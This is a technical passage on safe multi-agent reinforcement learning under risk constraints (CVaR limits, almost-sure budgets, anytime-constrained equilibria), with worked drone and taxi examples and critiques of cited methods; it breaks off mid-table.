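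A more practical problem with several agents is that somebody has to broadcast the team's running total, as with the memory bit for chance constraints. Agents that don't know the total cannot become more careful once the team has used up its lightly penalized units.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose a storm hits 5% of missions and costs 100 whatever the drones do, calm missions cost nothing, and the average cost of the worst tenth of missions must not exceed 50. The worst tenth consists of the stormy missions and an equal number of calm ones, so its average cost is 50 and the plan is acceptable.

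Suppose the team checks its plan against the same limit again once it knows the weather. In a storm, the CVaR of the mission is 100, twice the limit, although nothing unforeseen has happened. In calm weather the CVaR is zero, so the limit of 50 appears to leave room for more risk. The team could then take a shortcut that costs 100 in 5% of calm missions, which raises the CVaR of calm missions to 50. But 9.75% of all missions would then cost 100, and the worst tenth would average 97.5. Reapplying the limit partway through would therefore almost double the risk the team originally accepted.

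This is time inconsistency: a plan that is optimal or permitted at the start may no longer look so by the same measure later on. Expected cost has no such problem, because the average over all missions is the weighted average of the stormy and calm averages. For CVaR, the tail fraction has to change with what happens. In *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2023) use the following decomposition, from earlier single-agent work:

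$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \xi(s')\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \xi(s')}(C \mid s').$$

The weights $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1. In the example, the storm gets a weight of 10 and calm weather 0.526. The team should therefore average over all missions after a storm (a tail fraction of 1), but only over the worst 5.3% in calm weather. By that measure the shortcut has a CVaR of 95. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the tail fraction at any step is the original one times the product of all the weights so far.

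The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, but it can fail to find the best policy. It computes a best continuation for each tail fraction, as if the team could choose its continuation after seeing the weights. But the team must choose its policy first, and the weights that single out the worst runs depend on that policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the method computes a tail return of 100 for actions whose true tail return is 0, and shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

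A fixed threshold avoids this problem. In the storm example, the threshold is $z = 0$ and the budget for expected excess is 5, and the storms use all of that budget. A team that keeps the threshold, the multiplier and its running total has no reason to change its plan in calm weather.

Designers can also apply a risk measure at every stage to the risk of the next stage. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as an alternative. The method is consistent over time, but it doesn't measure the average of the worst missions. For the team that takes the shortcut, the stage-by-stage figure is 75, although its worst tenth of missions averages 97.5.

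### CVaR as an objective

Much of the older work on risk-averse agents optimises CVaR without setting a budget. In the corridor example, a team that minimises the CVaR of its cost ignores reward, so it waits in every run and earns 10. A team that maximises the average reward of its worst tenth of runs ignores harm and races every time, because racing always earns 60. A weighted sum of the two objectives would need its weights tuned, like any weighted sum of reward and cost.

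In CVaR QD-learning, by Al Maruf and colleagues, several agents together estimate the CVaR of the average cost over all agents. Each agent observes the full state but only its own cost. After every step, it updates its table of action values using that cost, then moves the entries towards those of its neighbours in a communication network. No central computer has to collect the costs, which is useful when information such as the desired temperature of a room is private.

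Al Maruf and colleagues proved that the agents' tables converge to one another. The claim that the underlying equation gives the optimal policy rests on the flawed decomposition, so agents can agree on a table that leads to the wrong action. The experiment had 40 agents, two states and two actions. The agents' estimates agreed after enough steps. They were also higher for smaller tail fractions, as CVaR is by definition. The agents acted at random throughout, so the experiment didn't test how well they behave when they follow what they have learned.

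### Charging several agents for the excess

Tabas and colleagues put the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to work as a constraint on self-interested agents. Again let $g(x)$ measure how far the joint state $x$ lies beyond a safety limit. At every step, the agents pay

$$\lambda\left([g(x) - z]_+ - \delta\right).$$

Their Proposition 8 states that if the discounted average of $[g(x)-z]_+$ is at most $\delta$, then

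$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(g(x)) \le z + \frac{\delta}{\alpha}.$$

The proof is the inequality derived above, with $g(x)$ in place of the episode cost. Their experiment uses a threshold of 0.2, $\delta = 0.005$ and a tail fraction of 0.1, which gives a guaranteed limit of 0.25.

As in Proposition 6, the guarantee applies to steps rather than whole runs, so the tail is the worst tenth of steps, weighted by the discount. The agents therefore don't need to track their running total of costs, but the guarantee again doesn't account for how bad steps cluster. Suppose 1% of the steps in 360-step missions have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. Leaving discounting aside, the worst tenth of steps has an average cost of 0.1, but the average cost of the worst tenth of missions can be anywhere from about 3.6 to 36, depending on how the bad steps cluster.

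The bound is tight only if $z$ is the value at risk, which is unknown before training. Earlier single-agent methods learned the threshold along with the policy. Tabas and colleagues write that extending this to several agents is not straightforward. The value at risk depends on the joint policy, so it shifts whenever any agent learns. They therefore set the threshold by hand: they trained once with $z = 0$, measured the value at risk in test runs, and trained again with a threshold close to it. A small error in the threshold loosens the bound only slightly because the bound is flat near its minimum. They also considered adjusting the threshold during training, but did not know whether that would be stable.

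The test again used two agents whose landmarks lie outside the safe region. Over five training runs, the new penalty brought the bound to its target. At the end of training, the bound differed from the measured CVaR by 3.7% with separate value functions for reward and cost, and by 7.6% with a single function for both.

The unmodified penalty, $\lambda\, g(x)$, led to an even lower CVaR but an overly conservative joint policy that earned less reward. An average limit is supposed to be the weaker kind, but the difference in thresholds explains at least part of this result. The unmodified penalty requires the average of $g$ to be at most 0, whereas a CVaR limit of 0.25 lets the average rise above 0. The agents could keep the spread small in this task, so the average limit was stricter. The experiment shows that the new penalty can steer CVaR to a chosen value, but not that tail limits generally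 reduce reward less than average limits do.

### WCMASAC

The most developed method for training cooperative agents under a CVaR limit is WCMASAC (worst-case multi-agent soft actor-critic), by Liu and colleagues. It extends WCSAC, a single-agent method that *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary primal-dual training with an estimate of CVaR in place of expected cost. The agents share one reward, and each has its own cost limits, although its costs may depend on everyone's actions. Training repeats these steps:

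1. The agents act, and the algorithm stores the states, joint actions, rewards and costs in a memory.
2. A reward critic, a network that sees the whole state and the joint action, learns to predict future reward. The prediction includes a bonus for entropy, which is higher the more random the agents' policies are.
3. A cost critic learns to predict the distribution of future cost. It outputs a set of quantiles, and its training target is the cost of the present step plus the discounted prediction for the next one.
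4. The algorithm computes CVaR from the upper quantiles and subtracts it, times a Lagrange multiplier, from the predicted reward.
5. The agents update their policies one after another, each taking account of the new policies of those before it, as in MACPO.

Suppose the cost critic outputs ten equally likely values: five zeros, then 1, 2, 4, 10 and 30. The mean is 4.7, and an ordinary cost critic would estimate only that. With a tail fraction of 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two largest values, which is 20.

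The updates are "soft" because no agent switches entirely to the action that looks best. The probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(v/\beta)$, where $v$ is its predicted reward minus the weighted tail cost and $\beta$ is a temperature. If two actions have values of 1 and 0 and the temperature is 0.5, the agent picks the better one 88% of the time. This keeps the agents exploring. Liu and colleagues argue that MACPO's cautious updates explore too little and let teams settle for a safe but mediocre joint policy. They prove that, with exact updates, the agents' performance never falls, the constraints hold, and the joint policy converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent favours better replies to the others without playing only the best one. The proof assumes that the team's tail risk splits up by agent, which is not true for many kinds of collision.

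This limit differs from one on the cost of whole runs because it does not count a shared cause toward the tail if that cause is already known from the state. The cost critic predicts only the cost still to come, so the team applies the same tail fraction afresh at every state, like the drones that checked their plan again after learning the weather. The penalty then averages these estimates over the stored states. In the storm example, if the state includes the weather, the critic correctly predicts 100 for missions that start in a storm and 0 for the others. The average over starting states is 5, but the worst tenth of missions costs 50 on average.

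Liu and colleagues tested WCMASAC on six tasks with simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker, two versions of a four-legged ant and two of a half-cheetah. In each task, two to six agents divide control of one robot's joints. The robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit. They compared WCMASAC with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and HASAC, an unconstrained method with the same entropy bonus. They also built Constrained-HASAC, which differs from WCMASAC in limiting expected cost instead of CVaR.

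| | Reward | Average episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| HASAC | highest | far above the limit |
| WCMASAC | above MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in all six tasks | within the limit in all six |
| Constrained-HASAC | above MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in all six tasks | within the limit in all six |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | below WCMASAC | occasionally above the limit in three tasks |
| MACPO | below WCMASAC | above the limit in most tasks |

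WCMASAC had a lower average cost than Constrained-HASAC in four of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues also tested tail fractions of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. Both cost and reward fell as the fraction shrank, so this setting controls the trade-off between speed and caution.

These results are stronger evidence for WCMASAC as a training method than for CVaR. Constrained-HASAC has no tail limit, yet it also stayed within the limits and beat the older methods. The entropy bonus and the way the agents learn from stored experience probably account for most of the advantage. The reported cost is the average over episodes, which is what Constrained-HASAC limits, whereas WCMASAC limits the CVaR. A smaller budget for the average would also lower that cost. Showing that the tail limit helps would require comparing the worst tenth of episodes at equal reward. Single-agent work does measure the tail. In *BCPPO*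 (2026), for instance, 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average while their CVaR exceeded it.

The tasks are also a weak test of simultaneous failures, because the agents are parts of one body with one speed and so cannot collide or fail separately. It is unknown how WCMASAC would perform with ten drones in a gust.

### When a price on the tail is enough

All of these methods rely on a multiplier, so it matters whether the right multiplier leads to the best permitted policy. It does for a single agent with an expected-cost constraint, because choosing at random between two permitted policies is also permitted. CVaR constraints lack this property. Suppose one policy always costs 10, and another costs 100 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. The worst tenth of runs averages 10 under each policy, so both meet a limit of 10. If the agent tosses a coin before each run to choose between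 them, the worst tenth averages 14.5, which exceeds the limit.

The two policies have different values at risk, 10 and 0, and this is the source of the trouble. For any one fixed threshold, the expected excess of a mixture is the average of the two expected excesses, and the usual theory applies. Lee and colleagues build on this. They study optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures of the form

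$$\min_z \left\{ z + \mathbb{E}[u(C - z)] \right\},$$

where the function $u$ says how heavily each excess or shortfall counts. Setting $u(x) = x_+/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $u(x) = x$ gives the mean. Like Tabas and colleagues, they measure risk over the steps that the agent visits, so they do not need the running total.

For a single agent and a fixed threshold, strong duality provably holds if some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. If this condition also holds for every threshold in a region around the best one, searching over those thresholds and penalizing the excess over each one gives the exact solution. The search must set the threshold first and then adapt the multiplier to it.

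Lee and colleagues leave open whether full duality holds when the policy and the threshold are both chosen for a given multiplier. It fails in the corridor. With a limit of 20 on the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes, the best average reward is 14.5. But when the multiplier is fixed, the threshold can be chosen to suit the policy. A team that always races can use a threshold of 100, and one that always waits can use 0. Neither has any cost above its threshold, so the multiplier simply applies to each team's cost. The tail limit then acts as a limit of 20 on average cost, and the lowest value that any multiplier can give is 20. The duality gap is therefore 5.5, even with a single controller.

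Agents that randomise separately can have a gap even at a fixed threshold. In the slow-fast game, a CVaR limit of 0.625 with a tail fraction of 0.8 again lets both agents go fast in at most half of the rounds, so the gap of 0.41 remains.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for the current threshold and multiplier, then adjusts both with a gradient step. Each adjustment requires a nearly optimal policy, so the method needs a lot of computation. They tested it on a simple simulated robot in four navigation tasks. Without constraints, the robot's average cost was between 38 and 207. With the CVaR limit, it was zero in all four tasks over the last ten episodes. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in the button-pressing task and from 21.9 to 13.6 in the goal-driving task, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in the box-pushing task. Ten episodes are few for judging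 a tail, since a failure that occurs in 10% of episodes has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. In separate tests with speed limits, the learned threshold settled at the matching upper quantile of the robot's measured speed, as the formula requires.

### Learning policy, threshold and price together

Borkar and Jain published an algorithm in 2014 that limits the CVaR of the whole episode cost and learns the threshold as it goes. Cheng (2026), in *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes it and tests a revised version on a team. The algorithm keeps a table of action values for every combination of state, step number and cost so far, and adjusts three things at different speeds:

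1. The action values change fastest, for the current threshold and multiplier.
2. The threshold changes more slowly. It rises if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed it, and falls otherwise.
3. The multiplier changes slowest. It rises if the estimated CVaR is above the limit.

Each quantity can then be updated as if the slower ones were nearly constant and the faster ones had already settled. Borkar and Jain proved that the process converges to a saddle point, where changing only the Lagrange multiplier, or only the policy and threshold, brings no improvement. The corridor example has no saddle point because of its duality gap, so the theorem does not apply to it.

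Cheng studied how the algorithm behaves long before it converges. The original version uses its estimates of future cost both to rank actions and to adjust the multiplier according to whether the team is over its cost limit. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, the ranking is still right, but the multiplier keeps rising unnecessarily. Cheng also found that the update rule for cost does not add up future costs correctly. The revised version fixes that rule, stores reward and cost in separate tables, and updates the multiplier by applying the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to the 8,000 most recent episode costs.

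In the test, one, two or three taxis moved between three lanes for 12 steps and incurred costs for hazards and lane changes. One central learner chose the joint action. The tail fraction was 0.1, and the limit on total cost was 1.6 per taxi. Each team size had five training runs of up to 6 million episodes. A run passed if its estimates had settled and its CVaR was at most 5% above the limit.

All five runs passed with one taxi, after a median of 360,000 episodes, and with two taxis, after a median of 720,000. No run passed with three taxis. In those runs, the multiplier reached its maximum of 200 after about 500,000 episodes and stayed there, while the CVaR of recent episodes remained about 16% above the limit. The learned policy's CVaR was only 4% above the limit when it ran without exploratory moves. With more taxis, at least one of them is exploring more often, and the costs of exploratory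 moves also affect the multiplier.

The size of the table probably explains the result. The table has 33,000 entries for one taxi and 48 million for three, and the three-taxi learner visited only about 5% of its entries in 6 million episodes. Cheng estimates that it would need roughly 87 times as much training. A stricter limit is not the explanation, because the limit grew in proportion to the number of taxis, while the spread of their total cost should grow more slowly, which if anything made the task easier.

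## Limits that must hold in every run

Under a CVaR limit of 20, the drones at the crowded corridor could race in 1.1% of runs. An almost-sure limit with the same budget forbids this, so they go through carefully every time and earn 14 instead of 14.5. The difference is small because careful flying always costs 10. When costs are random, agents must track their accumulated cost to use most of a budget without ever exceeding it.

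### The remaining budget as part of the state

Lu and Yi's method tracks the remaining budget to compute the probability of overrunning it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same number to enforce an almost-sure constraint on a single agent. The name is short for "safety augmented". The agent observes its remaining budget $b_t$ along with the ordinary state. The budget starts at $b_0 = d$, and after each step it becomes

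$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the update just subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. With discounting, it also divides the result by the discount factor $\gamma$, because later costs count for less. For example, with a budget of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at the first step has 9 left. This covers a cost of 10 at the next step, which is discounted to 9.

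Costs are never negative, so once the remaining budget falls below zero, it stays there. From then on, the agent receives a penalty $-M$ at every step instead of its reward. If $M$ were infinite, any policy with a positive probability of overrunning the budget would have an expected reward of minus infinity, so any policy with a finite expected reward would stay within the budget with probability one. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier, and it works with any ordinary learning algorithm because it changes only the environment.

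In practice $M$ has to be finite. Sootla and colleagues proved that the best attainable value approaches that of the infinite penalty as $M$ grows, but at any fixed $M$ the best policy may still risk a rare violation. Suppose $M$ is 200 and a shortcut earns 5 extra, with a 0.01% chance of overrunning the budget with 100 steps to go. The expected penalty is about $0.0001 \times 100 \times 200 = 2$, so the best policy takes the shortcut. The penalty is the same whatever the agent does after the overrun, so the agent does not learn from it to limit further damage.

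Sootla and colleagues tested policies from five training runs on 100 trajectories. In a task where a pendulum has to swing up while avoiding certain angles, three standard algorithms with the modification never exceeded the budget, whereas their Lagrangian versions sometimes did. In a harder robot navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget even with the modification.

On a double pendulum with no randomness in its motion, the methods with an average limit favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average cost met the limit but individual costs varied widely. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent, the agent left part of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

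Tracking the remaining budget also lets one policy work with different starting budgets. An agent trained with starting budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only with a budget of 60.

### Two agents drawing on one budget

Suppose two delivery drones may together make at most 10 units of noise over a neighbourhood. Both have to fly, drone 1 first. The numbers are invented:

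| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | reward 8, noise 4 or 8 with equal probability | reward 5, noise 2 |
| Drone 2 | reward 8, noise 6 | reward 5, noise 2 |

If drone 2 knows how much noise drone 1 made, drone 1 can take the direct route. When drone 1 makes 4 units of noise, 6 are left in the budget and drone 2 also flies direct. When drone 1 makes 8, drone 2 takes the detour. Together they earn 14.5 on average and never exceed the budget. If drone 2 doesn't know, it has to allow for the louder flight every time, and together they can earn at most 13.

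The loss from not remembering past costs can be much larger. In a single-agent example by McMahan and Zhu, the first step uses either the whole budget or none of it, with equal probability. The second step offers a reward $x$ for an action that uses the whole budget. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the action whenever the budget is unspent, so it earns $x/2$ on average. An agent that doesn't remember can never take the action, because it might exceed the budget, so it earns nothing, however large $x$ is.

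Now suppose drone 2's detour makes 4 units of noise instead of 2. After a loud flight by drone 1, only 2 units of the budget are left, so drone 2 has no permitted route. Drone 1 must therefore always take the detour, even though its direct route alone never exceeds the budget.

If the drones belong to competing companies, the order matters too. With the original numbers, if drone 1 goes first, it earns 8 and drone 2 earns 6.5 on average. If drone 2 goes first, it flies direct and leaves only 4 units, so drone 1 has to take the detour and earns 5.

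When agents act at the same moment, each needs to know what the others are about to do as well as how much of the shared budget remains. Suppose two drones have 6 units left between them, and each can use 4 by flying loudly or 1 by flying quietly. Either drone can fly loudly without exceeding the budget, but if both do, they use 8 units.

### Why a budget of zero makes prices unstable

If no violation is acceptable, there is no budget to track. If costs are also non-negative, the almost-sure constraint is the same as $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$, because their expected value can be zero only if they are zero with probability one.

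This looks like good news for ordinary primal-dual training, which handles expected costs. But with $d = 0$ the update of the Lagrange multiplier becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\, \hat{C},$$

and since the measured cost $\hat{C}$ is never negative, $\lambda$ can only rise. With a step size of 0.05, a hundred early batches with an average cost of 2 raise it to 10. It stays at 10 or above even if the agents have since become almost perfectly safe. The cost part of the policy gradient is proportional to $\lambda$, so a single collision in a late batch can change the policy drastically. The usual condition for strong duality also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero and so none meets the limit with room to spare.

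Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, observed this in MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its published code updates the multiplier with a step size of $10^{-7}$, so the multiplier barely moves from its starting value and acts as a fixed penalty weight. When they raised the step size to 0.003, training became less stable.

### Def-MARL: a target instead of a price

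Zhang and colleagues' own method, Def-MARL, is for cooperative agents and replaces the price with a target for the reward. They minimise a task cost, but the idea is easier to follow in terms of reward. Let $h(\pi)$ be the worst safety violation by any agent at any step, negative if all agents stay safe throughout. Let $R(\pi)$ be the team's total reward and $w$ a target for it. Some joint policy is safe and reaches the target exactly when

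$$\min_\pi \max\{\, h(\pi),\; w - R(\pi) \,\} \le 0.$$

The highest target that passes this test is the best reward a safe team can earn. This is the epigraph form of the problem, named after the region above a function's graph.

In the drone corridor example, let $h$ be $-1$ if the drones wait, 1 if they go through carefully and 2 if they race. With a target of 10, the maximum for waiting is 0, so waiting passes. With a target of 14, the maximum is 4 for waiting, 1 for careful flying and 2 for racing, so no option passes. The drones therefore have to wait under a zero budget.

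Training reduces the larger of the two terms, the violation or the shortfall in reward. A high target $w$ does not enlarge the gradients the way a high multiplier does, because the target is only added to the other quantities. The policy takes the target as an input and trains on many random values of it. After a step with reward $r$, the remaining target is $w - r$, much as each cost reduces the remaining budget in Sauté RL.

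After deployment, each agent uses its local observations to search for the highest target at which its learned safety estimate still predicts no violation. In theory, connected agents should then share their targets and all adopt the most cautious one. Zhang and colleagues left out this sharing step in their main experiments and found that omitting it made little difference.

Def-MARL was compared with fixed penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks, using the same Def-MARL settings throughout. It was about as safe as the most cautious of these methods and performed the tasks about as well as the least cautious. In one task, three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. Under the other methods, low penalties led to one agent being left behind, and high penalties led the agents to ignore the goals.

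In the six tasks with three moving agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole run. The share of runs in which every agent stayed safe can be lower. This difference matters most in a test where a policy trained with 8 agents controlled 512. In that test, 99.5% of agents stayed safe, leaving an average of about 2.6 unsafe agents per run, so many runs may have contained a violation.

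A safety margin helps because the learned estimate has errors. In a task called Line, a larger margin raised the share of safe agents from 93.4% to 100%, but the task cost, which should be low, also rose from 0.102 to 0.127.

Zhang and colleagues also flew Def-MARL on small Crazyflie drones. In one task, three drones pass a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals. In the other, two drones keep a moving target in view without coming too close to it. The comparison was with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones' motion. Each method flew each task from 16 starting positions:

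| | Def-MARL | Central planner | Separate planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: successful flights | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Target: flights without a violation | 100% | 100% | 43.75% |
| Target: average steps out of view | 85.5 | 206 | 251 |

The central planner's score in the corridor rose to 87.5% once it was given each drone's assigned goal, which the separate planners already had. Seven drones with Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine of their flights. These results are impressive for real hardware, but a team that fails in 10% of flights would still have a 19% chance of completing 16 in a row. The guarantee holds only for exactly optimal policies and value functions, and the theory leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays.

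### Removing joint actions that could overrun

When the possible costs and transitions are known, an algorithm can compute exactly which actions are safe. This works for anytime constraints too, where negative costs can refill the budget. McMahan and Zhu developed the approach for one agent, and McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, extended it to Markov games. For games it runs as follows:

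1. Start with the initial state and an accumulated cost of zero.
2. For each pair of state and accumulated cost, keep only the joint actions that cannot take the total over the budget at this step, whatever happens.
3. Add every new pair that these joint actions can lead to, and continue until the last step.
4. Work backwards. Delete a pair if it has no joint action left, and delete a joint action if any of its possible outcomes is a deleted pair.
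5. Solve the game that remains.

In the version of the noise example with the louder detour, step 2 keeps drone 1's direct route because 8 units fit within 10. When only 2 units are left, drone 2 has no permitted route, so step 4 deletes that pair. Step 4 also deletes drone 1's direct route, because one of its two outcomes leads to that pair.

With one agent, the backward deletion isn't necessary, because the algorithm can give dead ends a value of minus infinity and the agent will avoid them if it can. This may fail in a game, because two agents can be stuck in an equilibrium where both get minus infinity and neither can escape by changing only its own strategy, even though a safe equilibrium exists.

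McMahan and Zhu also proved that an agent under an anytime constraint never needs to randomise. For any randomised policy, some deterministic policy earns at least as much without raising the highest possible accumulated cost. The result also holds for a cooperative team, because its joint policy can be treated as one agent's policy. If all its members see the state and the accumulated cost, they need no shared coin. In the slow-fast game with a budget of 0.5, an almost-sure limit rules out "both fast", and the team earns 3 by always going slow.

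### Equilibria when overruns are forbidden

In McMahan's games, every player has a budget. A joint policy is feasible if all players stay within their budgets at every step with probability one. A feasible joint policy is an anytime-constrained equilibrium if no player can earn more by changing their own policy while keeping the joint policy feasible. A change that would put another player over budget therefore does not count.

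When the rules forbid a combination of actions rather than individual ones, whether one agent may take an action depends on what the others do. With 6 units of noise left, either drone may fly loudly, but not both. If the drones randomise independently and each sometimes flies loudly, they will sometimes do so together. So at most one of them can ever choose the loud flight at that point, unless they share a signal that randomly picks which drone may fly loudly.

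McMahan's algorithm works backwards through the game and solves a linear program for each pair of state and accumulated cost. The program assigns probabilities to the permitted joint actions so that no player gains by a permitted deviation. The result is a correlated equilibrium, so the players need a mediator's signal. If costs take finitely many values, such an equilibrium exists whenever a feasible joint policy exists, and no Slater condition is needed.

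A one-step game disproves McMahan's claim that the same holds for players who randomise separately, provided they have a feasible joint policy of that kind. Two drones each choose one of three radio channels arranged in a ring. Drone 2 earns 1 if it picks drone 1's channel. Drone 1 earns 1 if it picks the channel after drone 2's. If drone 1 picks the channel before drone 2's in the ring, both exceed their budgets.

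At most one drone can randomise here, because if one uses two channels, the other has only one permitted channel left. When one drone's choice is fixed, the other strictly prefers one of its two permitted channels, so it does not randomise either. Drone 2 then moves to drone 1's channel, drone 1 moves to the next, and they continue round the ring without reaching an equilibrium. A mediator who draws one of the six permitted pairs at random solves the problem, because a drone that ignores the mediator's signal then risks breaking the budget.

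The running time depends on how many different accumulated costs are possible. With non-negative whole-number costs and a budget of 100, there are 101 permitted totals. A team with one shared budget has to track only these, while ten agents with separate budgets may have to track $101^{10}$ combinations, or about $10^{20}$. In general, the algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the number of digits needed to write the costs, which makes it fixed-parameter tractable. The size of the game also matters, because its description lists every joint action.

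When costs have many digits, the players can round each cost down to a multiple of some unit $\ell$. Each rounding lowers a cost by less than $\ell$, so after $H$ steps the true total exceeds the budget by at most $H\ell$. Choosing $\ell = \varepsilon / H$ limits the overrun to $\varepsilon$. For a mission of 360 steps and a permitted overrun of 1, the unit is $1/360$. The computation takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and no single cost is vastly larger than the budget. The running time grows quickly with the number of players. With ten separate budgets, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of combinations by about 1,000.

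Designers who cannot accept any overrun can lower the budget by $\varepsilon$ beforehand, as McMahan and Zhu do for one agent. The reward may then drop abruptly. In the original noise example, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.9 rules out drone 1's direct route, because after a loud flight drone 2 could no longer stay within the budget even by taking the detour. The best average reward falls from 14.5 to 13.

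In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random one-agent problems, the drop was much smaller. The version with the lowered budget earned nearly as much as the version that could overrun, even in the worst of ten trials. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in two seconds.

### Why finding any feasible policy can be hard

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard even for one agent with one budget, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. It is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. At each step the agent may take an item, which earns the item's value and adds its weight to a total that must not exceed the budget. Finding a feasible policy is trivial in this special case, because the agent can refuse every item.

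With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. At each step the agent receives the next number and must charge it to one of two budgets, each equal to half the list's total. For the list 3, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, both budgets are 5. The agent stays within both if it charges 3 and 2 to one budget and the remaining numbers to the other. Because the charges always add up to 10, a feasible policy must charge exactly 5 to each budget. An algorithm that finds feasible policies would therefore solve every partition problem.

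McMahan turns this into a game by giving each of two players one of the budgets and letting only one player's choices matter. The argument doesn't depend on the rewards, so finding any feasible joint policy is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games. No efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee a feasible joint policy with a reward close to the best, so the approximation relaxes the budget instead.

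The result is only a limited obstacle for teams. Partition is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and the exact algorithm handles short ones well. A cooperative team with a single shared budget and non-negative costs also avoids the problem, because a central planner can work backwards to find the joint policy with the lowest worst-case total. If that total exceeds the budget, no joint policy is feasible.

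### States from which no joint policy is safe

Many safety rules concern states instead of totals, such as a minimum distance between robots at every moment. Agents can be in a state that breaks no rule but makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on in a narrow aisle, each moving at 2 metres per second and able to change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second. If both brake fully, they need 4 metres between them to stop. At a distance of 3 metres they haven't touched, but no joint policy can prevent the collision.

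*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* deals with such states for cooperative agents. It uses a controlled invariant set, a concept from control theory for a set of states that agents can stay within forever if they start there. The agents learn a safety value function that identifies this set while they learn to earn reward. The paper proves convergence to a generalized Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's reward by changing its own policy in a way that the others' policies allow.

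The learned region comes from an equilibrium in safety, where no agent can make the team safer by changing its own policy alone. This can be too pessimistic. If one robot in the aisle brakes and then reverses while the other drives on, it needs 8 metres to avoid the collision. At 5 metres, braking prevents a crash only if both robots do it. If the safety value records only whether they crash, "neither brakes" is an equilibrium, and the robots may treat a crash as unavoidable at 5 metres. A value that also records the speed of impact would give each robot a reason to brake even if the other does not.

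With three or more agents, pairwise checks can miss dangerous states, as in the leaky corners that Choi and colleagues describe. The backward deletion in McMahan's algorithm avoids this problem because it works on the joint state of all agents, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### When no policy can give the guarantee

An almost-sure constraint is broken if a violation has any positive probability, however small. Suppose drones keep 10 metres apart, and at each step wind changes the distance by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The chance that this error closes the gap is about 3 in 10 million per step, or at most about 1 in 10,000 over a mission of 360 steps. The drones easily meet a chance constraint that limits the probability of collision to 0.1%. But a normal distribution has no upper limit, so no spacing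 makes the probability zero, and no joint policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint.

For the same reason, McMahan and Zhu assume that costs are bounded above. If every action could cause an arbitrarily large cost, step 2 of the algorithm would remove all actions. Designers can assume a maximum wind speed instead, but then the guarantee holds only as long as the wind does not exceed it.

An agent outside the team's control causes a similar problem. If another company's drone could make 10 units of noise over the neighbourhood, the two delivery drones could not fly at all. If it can make at most 3, they can plan with the remaining 7, but both then have to take the detour, and their reward falls from 14.5 to 10 even if the other drone never appears. An equilibrium does not protect against this, because its definition ignores deviations that break a budget, and an agent can still make them.

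Data alone cannot establish the guarantee either. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run has a 99% chance of never appearing in 10,000 runs, so the agents need to know from physics or design which outcomes are possible. They may also break the limit while they are still learning. Sootla and colleagues do not prevent violations during training, and McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent could learn a feasible policy without violating the limit along the way.

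## Dividing a joint risk limit among agents

Agents can use a joint limit most fully when each knows how much of it the team has already used. If they act separately, the designer can give each agent a fixed share of the limit in advance. In the first version of the noise example, with shares of 8 and 2 units, drone 1 flies direct and drone 2 takes the detour. Together they earn 13, compared with 14.5 when they share information.

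Giving each agent a share of the joint limit requires the team's cost to be the sum of the agents' own costs. A near-collision involves two drones, so the designer first has to divide its cost between them, for example half to each. Even then, one drone can use up another's share of the limit by flying at it.

### Which risks add up

Suppose two agents each lose 10 with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing. The table compares the sum of their separate figures with the team's actual figure, for a tail fraction of 0.05:

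| | Sum of separate figures | Team, independent losses | Team, losses always together | Team, losses never together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
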